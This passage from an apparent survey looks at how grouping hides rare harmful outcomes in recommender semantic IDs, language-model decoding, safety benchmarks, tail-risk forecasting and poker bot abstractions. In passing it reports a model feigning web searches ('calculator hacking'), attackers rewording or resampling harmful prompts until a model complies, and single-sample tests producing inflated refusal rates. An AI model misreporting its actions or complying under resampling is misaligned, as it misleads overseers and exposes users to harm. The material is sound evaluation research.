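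Grouping users is an alternative to grouping items. In *Clustering Context in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Guzmán-Olivares, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) note that real logs rarely cover every item in every context, so they fill the gaps with records from similar users. This helps if the old policy showed the item to someone similar, but it assumes that users in a cluster respond alike to the same item. That assumption fails for the antibiotic that kills one patient in 10,000, because the susceptible patient looks like all the others.

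### Semantic IDs

In some newer recommenders, the groups are part of the output. The system gives every item a semantic ID, a short sequence of codes learned from the item's content. It recommends an item by generating its codes one at a time, much as a language model generates tokens.

To create the codes, a neural network first turns the item's text, images or sound into an embedding. An algorithm finds the nearest point on a list of learned centres, records that centre's number as the first code and subtracts the centre from the embedding. It repeats this on the remainder, using a new list for each further code. Four codes with 256 values each give about 4.3 billion possible IDs.

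Similar items usually share their early codes, so each prefix, or beginning of an ID, defines a cluster. Each further code divides that cluster into smaller ones. *Speculative Decoding for Semantic-ID-Based Generative Recommendations* (2026) explains that the probability of generating a prefix equals the total probability of all the items whose IDs start with it. The system can therefore calculate how often it will choose a group without listing its members.

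Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Semantic RL*, applied reinforcement learning to these codes. Their system, HSRL, addresses the problem that a catalogue changes all the time, while an ordinary policy needs one output for each item. HSRL's policy outputs only codes, and a fixed lookup table converts them into items. It works as follows:

1. A network summarises the user's profile and recent activity as a list of numbers.
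2. From this summary, the policy gives a probability to each possible first code.
3. It averages the embeddings of the first codes, weighted by those probabilities, and subtracts the result from the summary.
4. It uses what is left to give probabilities to the second codes, and continues in this way to the last level.

The user's response gives only one reward for the whole ID, so a critic estimates a value at each level to help spread the credit among the codes. In a seven-day test on a short-video advertising platform, HSRL raised revenue by 1.25%.

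Because the third step subtracts an average over all the first codes, the probabilities of the second codes don't depend on which first code the policy picks. Suppose a system uses two codes per item, and for some user the first code is 3 with a probability of 50% and the second is 7 with a probability of 20%. The item with the ID (3, 7) then has a probability of 10%. To make that item rarer for this user, the policy must make code 3 or code 7 rarer, which also affects every other item that uses that code. A penalty for one bad item therefore spreads to harmless items that share a code with it, and good results from those items push the bad item's probability back up.

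HSRL also applies what its policy has learned about old items to new ones, so it can recommend a video without further training as soon as the video has codes. Wang and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it also means that the policy gives a harmful video that resembles popular ones a high probability before anyone has reacted to it.

### Testing a new policy at the level of codes

Betlei used prefixes of semantic IDs as the clusters for off-policy evaluation. The main experiment simulated logs for 7,339 videos, using click rates from a dataset in which a video service had shown videos at random. The new policy's true click rate was 0.499. With 5,000 log records, the typical error in estimating that rate was 0.155 with item weights and 0.087 with cluster weights. K-means clusters were just as accurate as the prefixes, but a recommender that generates semantic IDs can supply prefix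 probabilities directly.

Betlei also proves a limit on the bias of the basic cluster-weighted estimate:

$$|\text{Bias}| \le 2\,L_q\,\delta^{\max}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{TV}^{\text{in}}(x)\big]$$

The last term measures how much the two policies disagree about choices inside clusters, on a scale from 0 to 1. The quantity $\delta^{\max}$ is the largest distance between any item's embedding and the point that represents its cluster, and $L_q$ is the most the expected reward can change per unit of distance. Betlei stresses that the worst-represented item determines the limit. Designers train codes to reduce the average distance, which can fall without improving the limit.

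For the group of 100, the disagreement is 0.0099. For one cluster to cover costs of both 1 and 10,000, $L_q\,\delta^{\max}$ must be at least 4,999.5, half the difference between them. The limit is then $2 \times 4{,}999.5 \times 0.0099 \approx 99$, which equals the actual error. But an analyst whose logs contain only costs of 1 would see no change in cost with distance, set $L_q$ to zero and conclude that there is no bias.

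The experiments also compared 16 candidate policies. When the candidates differed in how often they chose each cluster, cluster weights ranked them somewhat better than item weights did, although both rankings were poor. When the candidates differed only inside clusters, cluster weighting averaged away the differences, and item weights ranked them at least as well. A new reranking rule that promotes one bad item over its neighbours changes a policy only inside a cluster.

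The logs also can't show how large the bias is. Betlei tried several ways of estimating it, and none reliably beat a rule that ignored bias. Estimating the bias takes evidence about individual items, and 5,000 records for 7,339 videos average less than one record per video.

Adding records generated by a new policy itself did work in the simulations. Betlei used one policy's records to choose how many codes the prefixes should have, and the choice usually suited other candidate policies too. An operator could get such records by running a new policy on a small share of real traffic. This would also find the bad item about 100 times faster than the old policy's logs would, because the item's share of the group is 1% under the new policy, but real users would see the item.

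### Several items under one code

Prefixes group items by design, but items can also be grouped by accident when several receive the same complete ID, which is called a collision. The recommender then can't rank one of those items above another.

Zhang, Szymanski and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Evaluation of Semantic-ID Tokenizers for Generative Recommendation*, measured how common collisions are, where different items share an ID, and how they distort test scores. They used three sets of Amazon products (scientific supplies, phone accessories and beauty products) and one set of local businesses from Yelp. Although the largest set had only 47,593 items and there were 4.3 billion available IDs, up to 30.52% of items shared their ID with at least one other item. The largest group with the same ID contained 65 businesses. Zhang and colleagues link the collisions to the coding methods and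 to the quality of the item descriptions, which on Yelp consisted of only a name and a list of categories.

The usual test hides a user's latest choice and checks whether the recommender predicts it. The hit rate is the share of tests in which the right ID appears among the ten that the recommender generates. If a small 3D printer and a standard one share an ID, generating that ID counts as a hit whichever printer the user bought.

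Zhang and colleagues corrected this by replacing each generated ID with all the items that have it, then giving partial credit. For example, suppose a list holds five items and three items come before the right ID. If three items share that ID, only two of them fit, which counts as two thirds of a hit. The table shows the collision rate for each method of making IDs, followed by how far the usual hit rate exceeded the corrected one.

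| Dataset | RK-Means | RQ-VAE | LETTER | QuaSID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific supplies | 30.52%; +103.36% | 20.42%; +72.48% | 1.24%; +4.82% | 5.41%; +2.54% |
| Phone accessories | 28.52%; +58.40% | 14.04%; +22.30% | 3.39%; +7.17% | 3.25%; +4.27% |
| Beauty products | 21.58%; +49.54% | 8.52%; +20.31% | 1.07%; +8.85% | 0.59%; +2.95% |
| Yelp | 15.73%; +32.59% | 9.05%; +15.59% | 8.59%; +12.84% | 6.23%; +8.40% |

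RK-Means applies k-means repeatedly, and RQ-VAE learns its codes with a neural network. LETTER and QuaSID extend RQ-VAE in ways that reduce collisions. In the worst case, RK-Means on scientific supplies, correction cut the hit rate by about half, from 0.1330 by the usual measure to 0.0654.

The errors were large enough to reverse conclusions. RK-Means was the best of the four methods on all three Amazon datasets by the usual measure, but the worst on all three after correction. A researcher who relied on the usual measure would have chosen RK-Means, which groups items the most and scored well partly for that reason.

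The usual score depends only on an item's group, so swapping the right item for any other with the same ID doesn't change it. The study measured accuracy, not safety, but the score can't distinguish a safe product from a dangerous one with the same ID, for the same reason it can't distinguish the two printers.

### Unique codes and item-level scores

One remedy is to give every item its own ID. Zhang and colleagues kept all the codes in each ID except the last, and reassigned last codes until no two items shared an ID. They changed as few codes as possible and chose new ones that stayed close to the items' embeddings. With RK-Means on scientific supplies, this changed the IDs of 875 of 4,344 items. After retraining, the corrected hit rate rose for all four methods on all four datasets, by 0.2% to 32.4%. Some of this gain comes from the scoring, since a hit on a unique ID gets full credit.

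A unique ID lets a policy or an overseer treat an item individually, but doesn't guarantee that either will. If two products' IDs differ only in the last of four codes, the recommender needs enough evidence to learn different probabilities for those last codes.

Unique IDs are also harder to maintain in a catalogue that keeps growing. In *Gryphon*, Tikhonovich, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) object to an earlier method that adds an extra code to separate colliding items, because the list of extra codes would have to grow with the catalogue and the system would need repeated retraining. Their system, built for a music service at the technology company Yandex, lets items share an ID. It generates IDs, looks up every item with those IDs and scores each one separately.

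The user's next track was among the system's top 1,000 82.5% of the time with an ordinary code-based recommender, 83.4% with one that had extra codes and 85.5% with Gryphon. In a seven-day test, Gryphon replaced more than 15 programs for finding candidate tracks, with no significant change in total listening time.

With item scores, colliding items no longer have to tie, but what the scores measure depends on how they were trained. Gryphon's scores predict what a user will play next, so a harmful item that many users would choose gets a high score. Looking up every item under an ID can also make a bad item a candidate more often. If the 100 items of the running example shared an ID, the bad one would become a candidate every time the system generated that ID, rather than once in 10,000 times. Whether a user saw it would then depend on the scores.

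### What "harmful" means in research on collisions

Some papers on semantic IDs distinguish harmful collisions from benign ones. *Stop Treating Collisions Equally* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls a collision harmful when it joins unrelated items, because the recommender then confuses them, whether or not either item is dangerous. Its method, QuaSID (listed in the table), pushes the embeddings of such items apart during training. It does not separate repeated copies of the same item or pairs that users tend to choose together. In a test on the shopping service of the video company Kuaishou, QuaSID increased completed orders for new items by up to 6.42%.

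Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Static Collision Handling* and let items share codes if their embeddings are similar enough. Items must be more similar to share more codes. This suits the aim of improving recommendations, and sales on Kuaishou rose by 0.98% in their test.

"Harm" here means less accurate recommendations, so for a dangerous tail action the labels can be the opposite of what safety requires. A genuine medicine and a convincing counterfeit have nearly the same pictures and descriptions, so the method of Pan and colleagues would tend to let them share codes. It would count a collision between the medicine and a garden chair as harmful, although that collision endangers nobody.

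### Does harmful content get through because of categories?

Operators can apply rules while a recommender is generating codes. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes a system that gives zero probability to any code that would lead outside a permitted set of IDs. *LEGIT* (2026) applies rules that can change with the user's location on a map and with what is already on the page. If a permitted item and a forbidden one have the same complete ID, a rule based only on codes must allow both or block both.

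A final check on each item avoids this problem. *RoutingTrie* (2026), a system from the shopping company Shopify, first looks for branches that contain items with the requested properties. It then looks up the items and compares each one with the full request. Using only the final check would be simpler, but the system might run out of suitable candidates and return too few items.

There is very little direct evidence that harmful content reaches users because a service ranks or moderates by category. The closest studies test item-level methods or compare labels, and none of them counts harmful items that passed because their category looked safe.

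*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) uses flags Kuaishou users placed on individual videos. It replaces doubtful recommendations with videos the user has already watched for long enough without flagging. In the Kuaishou data, this brought the chance of picking a flagged video close to zero. *First, do no harm* (Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues, 2026) lowers the ranking of individual items that could endanger a user with suicidal thoughts. In simulations, this blocked harmful recommendations during a crisis with a modest loss of accuracy. Both results suggest that item-level information is useful, but neither shows how much harm a category-level rule would have missed.

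Coarse filters, such as keyword blocklists and fixed rules, also often block large amounts of acceptable content because they ignore context, according to *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026).

Research on misinformation comes closest to a comparison, because many datasets label whole publishers. *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs* (2024) explains that a news site's reliability score summarises how likely its articles are to contain misinformation. *Yesterday's News* (2024) warns that researchers often use such scores in place of article labels, although an article's reliability can differ from its publisher's. Even an article's own label can mislead, since the article may contain many true statements and "a single blatant lie".

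Some evidence supports labelling by group. *Identifying Misinformation from Website Screenshots* (2021) cites two earlier studies in which programs that learned from labels for whole sites lost almost no accuracy when tested on individual articles. A site's label usually fits its articles, so the cheaper site labels are good enough for most purposes.

Accuracy is an average, so a program that marks every article on a reliable site as safe could be 99.99% accurate and still miss the one article in 10,000 that recommends a fatal dose of a medicine. To measure these misses directly, researchers would have to label individual items for harm, run category-level and item-level checks on the same catalogue, and count the harmful items that only the item-level check stops.

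## Language model outputs grouped by meaning or by verdict

A chatbot can give so many different answers that the people who run and test it rarely consider each one separately. They may discard unlikely words, count answers with the same meaning as one answer, or give a prompt a verdict based on a single answer. Each kind of grouping affects a rare harmful answer differently.

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a program called the sampler picks one. Engineers call this decoding. They can adjust it with a temperature $T$, which changes each token's probability $p_i$ to

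$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A low temperature favours the likeliest tokens. At zero the sampler always takes the likeliest one, which is greedy decoding.

Suppose a model is asked for an adult's maximum daily dose of paracetamol in grams. It assigns a probability of 90% to "4", the usual limit, 8% to "3", 1.99% to "2" and 0.01% to "40", a potentially fatal dose. Sampling at a temperature of 1 produces "40" once in 10,000 answers on average. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces this to about once in 80 million, and raising it to 1.5 increases it to about once in 550.

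### Discarding unlikely tokens

Many samplers also drop the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps tokens in order from the most likely down until their total probability reaches $p$. Both then scale up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 100%.

| Next token | No truncation | Top-k, $k = 3$ | Top-p, $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 90.01% | 91.8% |
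| 3 | 8% | 8.00% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 1.99% | 0 |
| 40 | 0.01% | 0 | 0 |

Here truncation sets the probability of the fatal dose to exactly zero, so the argument's third premise, that the system can select the bad action, is false for this token at this point in the text. But with $k = 50$ the sampler would keep "40", because only three tokens are more likely. Neither method would remove "40" if a prompt made it the most likely token.

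Truncation doesn't help when the danger lies in a combination of likely tokens. Suppose an answer involves four choices. At each one, the model has a 90% chance of producing a standard option and a 10% chance of producing an alternative that is harmless by itself. If the four alternatives are dangerous together, the model produces the dangerous answer one time in 10,000. Top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps both options at every step, so it leaves that rate unchanged.

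Whoever runs the model also chooses the settings, so a developer who tests with truncation on learns little about how the model behaves when a customer turns it off.

### One answer for each meaning

Some programs sample several answers to the same question, cluster those with the same meaning and keep one from the largest cluster. This suits questions whose correct answer can be worded in many ways, but two nearly identical answers can differ in one dangerous detail. A program that compares embeddings with a loose threshold could easily group "Take one tablet twice a day with food" with "Take ten tablets twice a day with food". A stricter program checks whether each answer implies the other, which should separate them.

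Suppose the model says "ten" once in 10,000 answers and the program samples 20 answers per question. The wrong answer then turns up in about one batch in 500, and what happens next depends on how the program uses the clusters:

- With loose clusters and a random representative, the user receives the wrong answer once in 10,000 questions, exactly as before. The program may also report that all 20 answers agree.
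- With strict clusters, the wrong answer is normally alone against 19 others, so the program discards it.
- If users receive individual answers and only a reviewer sees the representatives, loose clusters can hide the wrong answer. A reviewer who always sees the most typical member of the cluster will almost never see "ten", while users still receive it at the old rate.

Ignoring meaning can also hide a risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, mostly measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, because calculating it takes only one pass through the model. They point out that this measurement misses the same instructions in a different word order. If 1,000 wordings of a harmful answer each have a probability of one in 10 million, their total probability is one in 10,000. Jones and colleagues therefore also ran a smaller test in which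 they sampled at least 100 answers per query and counted those containing a telltale keyword. This catches rewordings, but it could also count an answer that mentions the keyword only as a warning.

Testers also group prompts by meaning when they let one wording stand for all the ways of asking a question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) checked how safe this is by having another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each. To measure very small probabilities, they made a less safe version of each model they tested by shifting its internal activations, sampled answers from that version and corrected for the change with importance sampling. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model, but it requires access to the model's weights.

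The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. When the researchers asked Microsoft's Phi-4 model for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability was about one in a million. For one rewording, it was 19%. That was the highest of the 25, so the probability for a typical rewording may be much lower, but an attacker can also try all 25.

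### One answer per safety test

Many safety tests send each harmful prompt once and record whether the model refused. This doesn't change the model's behaviour, but it can hide a rare failure. Suppose a test has 500 prompts, and the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a harmful answer each time it receives one. The test will find no harmful answers 95% of the time, and the developer can then report a refusal rate of 100%. If users send such prompts a million times, they will receive about 100 harmful answers.

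*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often the verdict changes when the prompt stays the same. Four models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful prompts from two standard benchmarks. They answered each prompt 20 times with truncation off, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed is the number that starts the sampler's sequence of random choices. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled all 70,080 answers as refusing, partly complying or complying.

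On average, 24.9% of prompts received more than one label. The table gives the share for each model across all 20 answers, and across the five answers at the lowest and highest temperatures.

| Model | All 20 answers | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

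Some verdicts changed even at temperature 0, where the sampler makes no random choices. Larsen attributes some of these changes to small differences in how graphics chips round numbers, and some to the judge. For Qwen 2.5, at least nine of the 81 changes at temperature 0 occurred even though all five answers were identical.

Some verdicts changed only between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of prompts with changing verdicts fell to 11.4%. The changes were also concentrated in certain subjects. A prompt's verdict was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. For Llama, 89% of requests for copyrighted text had unstable verdicts, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

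For Llama, a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers in 92.5% of cases, and three answers matched it in 95%. Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for decisions about deployment. Using more samples makes benchmark scores more repeatable, but the majority label can also hide rare harm. If a model refuses 19 times and complies once, the majority label is "refuse", even though a 5% compliance rate would mean 50,000 harmful answers in a million requests.

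An attacker can send the same prompt more than once. Larsen calculated that the median attacker would need two attempts among the 454 combinations of model and prompt that produced at least one fully compliant answer. But the study had 20 answers per prompt, so the lowest nonzero compliance rate it could record was 5%.

Angell and colleagues looked for much rarer failures by sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. They compared the results with a single greedy answer.

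| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many samples, even a very accurate judge can distort the result. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if the model never misbehaved. But the low figure for Olmo implies that the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers. If the judge's error rate was similar for the two Llama models and Qwen, most of the increase for those models was real.

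### Forecasting failures too rare to test

A developer can't sample 10,000 answers to every query users might send. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, proposed estimating the risk of a large deployment from a small test. Their method uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if no test answer was harmful, these probabilities distinguish a query with a 1% chance of producing the behaviour from one with a one-in-a-billion chance.

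The method has four steps:

1. Draw test queries from the same source as future queries, and estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which spreads out the small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share $S$ of queries that score higher, and fit the straight line $\ln S = a\psi + b$.
4. Extend the line to the point where $S = 1/n$, with $n$ the number of queries expected in deployment. The score there is $-(\ln n + b)/a$. Converting it back to a probability gives $Q(n)$, the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches.

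$Q(n)$ is an extreme quantile. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, in which the largest values drawn from many distributions follow one of a few patterns. The researchers assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the line is roughly straight at high scores.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. A tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The method therefore predicts that one query in 100,000 will have an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%, although every test query had a far lower probability.

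Jones and colleagues use these quantiles to forecast three kinds of risk:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the $n$ queries, and $Q(n)$ is its forecast.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, about one query in 2.6 million would exceed 10%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once: $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$.

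They can differ greatly, as these invented cases with a million queries show:

| Elicitation probabilities | Worst-query risk | Queries above 10% | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every query one in a million | 0.0001% | None | 63% |
| One query 50%, the rest zero | 50% | One in a million | 50% |
| Every query 9% | 9% | None | Almost 100% |

Behaviour frequency labels each query only "above" or "below", so it can hide risk just as a single refusal label can. The frequency is zero in the last row, although the model would give about 90,000 harmful answers. In their experiments, Jones and colleagues also observed the first row's pattern, in which the aggregate risk could be high even though no single query was likely to succeed.

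### How accurate the forecasts are

The main experiments tested four models from Anthropic's Claude family on requests for dangerous information. The researchers fitted a line to the highest scores from 100 to 1,000 test queries and used it to forecast the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Assuming a bell curve for all the scores instead gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250, and forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

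Forecasts of behaviour frequency were typically off by a factor of six or seven, and forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries by a factor of about 20. The method did better in the smaller test that counted keywords in sampled answers, where forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of 1.5. A developer can therefore use the method to tell a risk of one in a million from one in a hundred, but not to set a precise limit.

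Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a forecast from ten scores depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the test. Their forecasts cover deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, and they drew the test and deployment queries from the same source.

A test set can also leave out the most dangerous kind of query in the group it represents. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 uses a trick that works on the model. A test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing no such prompt, in which case the line describes only the ordinary ones. A deployment of 100,000 prompts would contain about 20 that use the trick.

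Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, in one example by a factor of about 60. This can happen when the sample is missing a kind of prompt, or when the line used for the forecast bends.

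Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, then trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. But a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, training without a safeguard made the forecasts more accurate but raised the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of their method therefore blocks training signals that would raise a prompt's risk.

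Better estimates for individual queries could also improve the forecasts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using its estimates in the method of Jones and colleagues. Angell and colleagues tried something similar when they used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases in the rest. The predictions were close, but the requests were split at random, so rewordings of the same request could appear in both groups. That makes the task easier than predicting risk for new subjects.

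### Replaying real conversations and climbing towards rare failures

OpenAI tests new models on past ChatGPT conversations, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The company removes the old model's last answer from each conversation and has the new model write another. A grader then counts how many of the new answers show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the prompts are a random sample of real use, the counts directly estimate how often each kind will occur after release.

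OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) analyses about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but the largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. That error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame most of their large errors on differences between the simulation and the real service.

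OpenAI says this method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rarer events in stages. A program generates random prompts, keeps the small share that produce the most extreme answers, slightly changes those prompts and repeats the process. It then multiplies the shares together. For example, if it keeps the top 10% three times and 20% of the final group crosses the danger line, the estimated probability is $0.1^3 \times 0.2$, or one in 5,000. The method needed as few as 200 answers, and it worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to their internals.

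Eshra and colleagues measured extremely long and repetitive answers, which waste computing power, rather than dangerous advice. They also used artificial sequences of tokens as prompts, so they caution against treating the results as rates for real use. The figures are better suited to comparing models under identical conditions.

### Does a one-in-a-million answer matter?

A failure this rare can still matter in a popular service, because the expected number of failures is the probability of failure multiplied by the number of prompts. OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT was receiving more than 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day*. In July 2026, the company announced that it had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

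| Chance per prompt | Expected failures a day, 1 million prompts | Expected failures a day, 2.5 billion prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 100 | 250,000 |
| One in a million | 1 | 2,500 |
| One in a billion | One every three years | 2.5 |

A behaviour exactly at OpenAI's measurement limit of one in 200,000 would occur 12,500 times a day.

The expected number is the probability multiplied by the number of prompts it applies to. If the one-in-a-million figure applies only to questions about medicines, and these make up 1% of all prompts, the expected number falls from 2,500 a day to 25.

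Whether 2,500 failures a day are tolerable depends on how much harm each one does. Users can ignore a mildly rude word, and few people would give up a useful service to avoid one. But recommending a fatal dose 2,500 times a day is far too often. Even if only one reader in 1,000 followed the advice, about 900 people a year would die. An operator could reasonably weigh those deaths against any that the model's good advice prevents, but would still have a strong reason to reduce them.

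By the same arithmetic, if one reader in 1,000 follows the advice, the failure rate would have to be below about one in 900 million prompts to keep the expected number of deaths below one a year. An overseer needs about $3/p$ checks to be likely to see a failure that occurs at rate $p$, so confirming this by random sampling would take about 2.7 billion answers, slightly more than a full day of ChatGPT's traffic.

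The expected number of failures is a poor guide when a single failure could cause an irreversible disaster. An average of 0.01 such failures a year means roughly a 10% chance of at least one within a decade. Against such harms, the operator needs a safeguard that works even when the model gives the bad answer, such as a limit on what anyone can do with that answer.

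## Opponents who act outside the groups: measurements from poker

A chatbot's operator can estimate how often ordinary users will trigger a rare failure, but the estimate doesn't help against someone who knows how to trigger it and wants to. The argument's third premise covers this case, since an opponent may select the bad action. Poker provides unusually clear measurements of what happens then, because programs for no-limit Texas hold'em group the bets an opponent can make, and researchers can count the chips the programs lose as a result.

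### Why programs list only a few bets

A poker program's strategy gives the probability of each action in every situation. In limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet, there are about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points. Lisý and Bowling (2016) note in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* that essentially solving this game took 11 terabytes of storage and over 900 years of processor time. The no-limit game has more than 10<sup>160</sup> decision points, largely because players can bet any number of chips they have.

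Designers therefore defined a smaller game with a few bet sizes, usually fractions of the pot (the chips already bet in the hand). They then computed an approximate Nash equilibrium for it, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

A real opponent can still bet any amount, so the program has to translate an unlisted bet into a listed one. Hard translation always picks the same listed size for a given bet. Randomised translation picks one of the two neighbouring sizes by chance, which makes the program less predictable. One such rule, which Ganzfried describes in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015), treats a bet $x$ as the smaller neighbour $A$ with probability

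$$f(x) = \frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}$$

and otherwise as the larger neighbour $B$, with all three measured as fractions of the pot. Suppose the opponent bets 100 chips into a pot of 500, and the nearest listed options are no bet at all and a quarter of the pot. Then $x = 0.2$, $A = 0$ and $B = 0.25$, so the program behaves as if there had been no bet one time in six.

Such errors matter because the size of a bet determines which hands are worth playing. Suppose the opponent makes the last bet of a hand, and the program's cards win 36% of the time. If the bet equals the pot, calling (matching the bet) gains an average of $0.36 \times 2 - 0.64 \times 1 = 0.08$ pots. If the bet is twice the pot, calling loses an average of 0.20 pots. A program that treats the larger bet as the smaller one will call and lose money. Here, the group is every real bet that the program treats as the same listed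 bet, and the opponent picks the one that hurts the program most.

### Exploitability

The usual measure of this weakness is exploitability, which is how much worse a strategy does against its best possible opponent than an equilibrium strategy would do:

$$\text{exp}(\sigma) = u(\sigma^*) - u(\sigma, \text{BR}(\sigma))$$

Here $u$ is the player's average winnings, $\sigma$ is the strategy, $\sigma^*$ is an equilibrium and $\text{BR}(\sigma)$ is the best response to $\sigma$. When two players alternate seats, an equilibrium strategy breaks even at worst, so exploitability is the best response's average winnings per hand.

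Researchers measure a program's losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mBB/h). The big blind is the larger of two bets that players must make before the cards are dealt, and the small blind is half as large. A player who folds (gives up) every hand loses the big blind in half of them and the small blind in the other half, an average of 750 mBB/h. A program that loses more than this would lose less by folding every hand.

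### A test that leaves the list

Nobody can compute the best response to a strategy in the full no-limit game. Lisý and Bowling instead built a simple test player, called local best response, that exploits a program while playing ordinary hands against it:

1. It starts by treating every pair of cards that the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each action by the program, it looks up how often the program takes that action with each pair, and updates the probabilities.
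3. It then estimates the value of each bet it could make, assuming that nobody bets again afterwards.
4. It picks the most valuable option, or folds if none is worth more than zero.

The estimate for raising by $a$ chips is

$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\big[w(P+a) - (1-w)(c+a)\big]$$

where $f$ is the chance that the program folds, $P$ is the pot, $w$ is the test player's chance of winning if the program stays in, and $c$ is the number of chips it must add to match the previous bet. The test player follows the rules of poker, so it can't win more on average than the best opponent would. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability.

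In the clearest case, a program distinguished every possible hand of cards but used only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and bet everything. It lost 90 mBB/h to the best opponent limited to those actions. Lisý and Bowling then let the opponent use 55 bet sizes, from a twentieth of the pot to about 95 times the pot, in the last two of the four betting rounds. The program lost 2,403 mBB/h, about 27 times as much as before and more than three times what it would lose by always folding. An opponent with just five bet sizes (the minimum, two, four and eight times the pot, and everything) won 1,849 mBB/h.

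Randomised translation reduced the loss only to 1,981 mBB/h, with a margin of error of 224. This is to be expected if the main problem is that the program has no suitable response to the real bet, since randomising only changes which unsuitable response it uses.

Human players found the same weakness. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands against a program called Claudico and won by about 92 mBB/h, a margin significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. Ganzfried, one of its developers, describes two hands that Claudico lost through translation. In one, it treated a raise as smaller than it was, so it played as if it had staked about 7,000 chips when it had staked nearly 10,000. It then folded, although it needed to win only about 25% of the time to justify playing on and would have won about 33% of the time against its opponent's actual cards.

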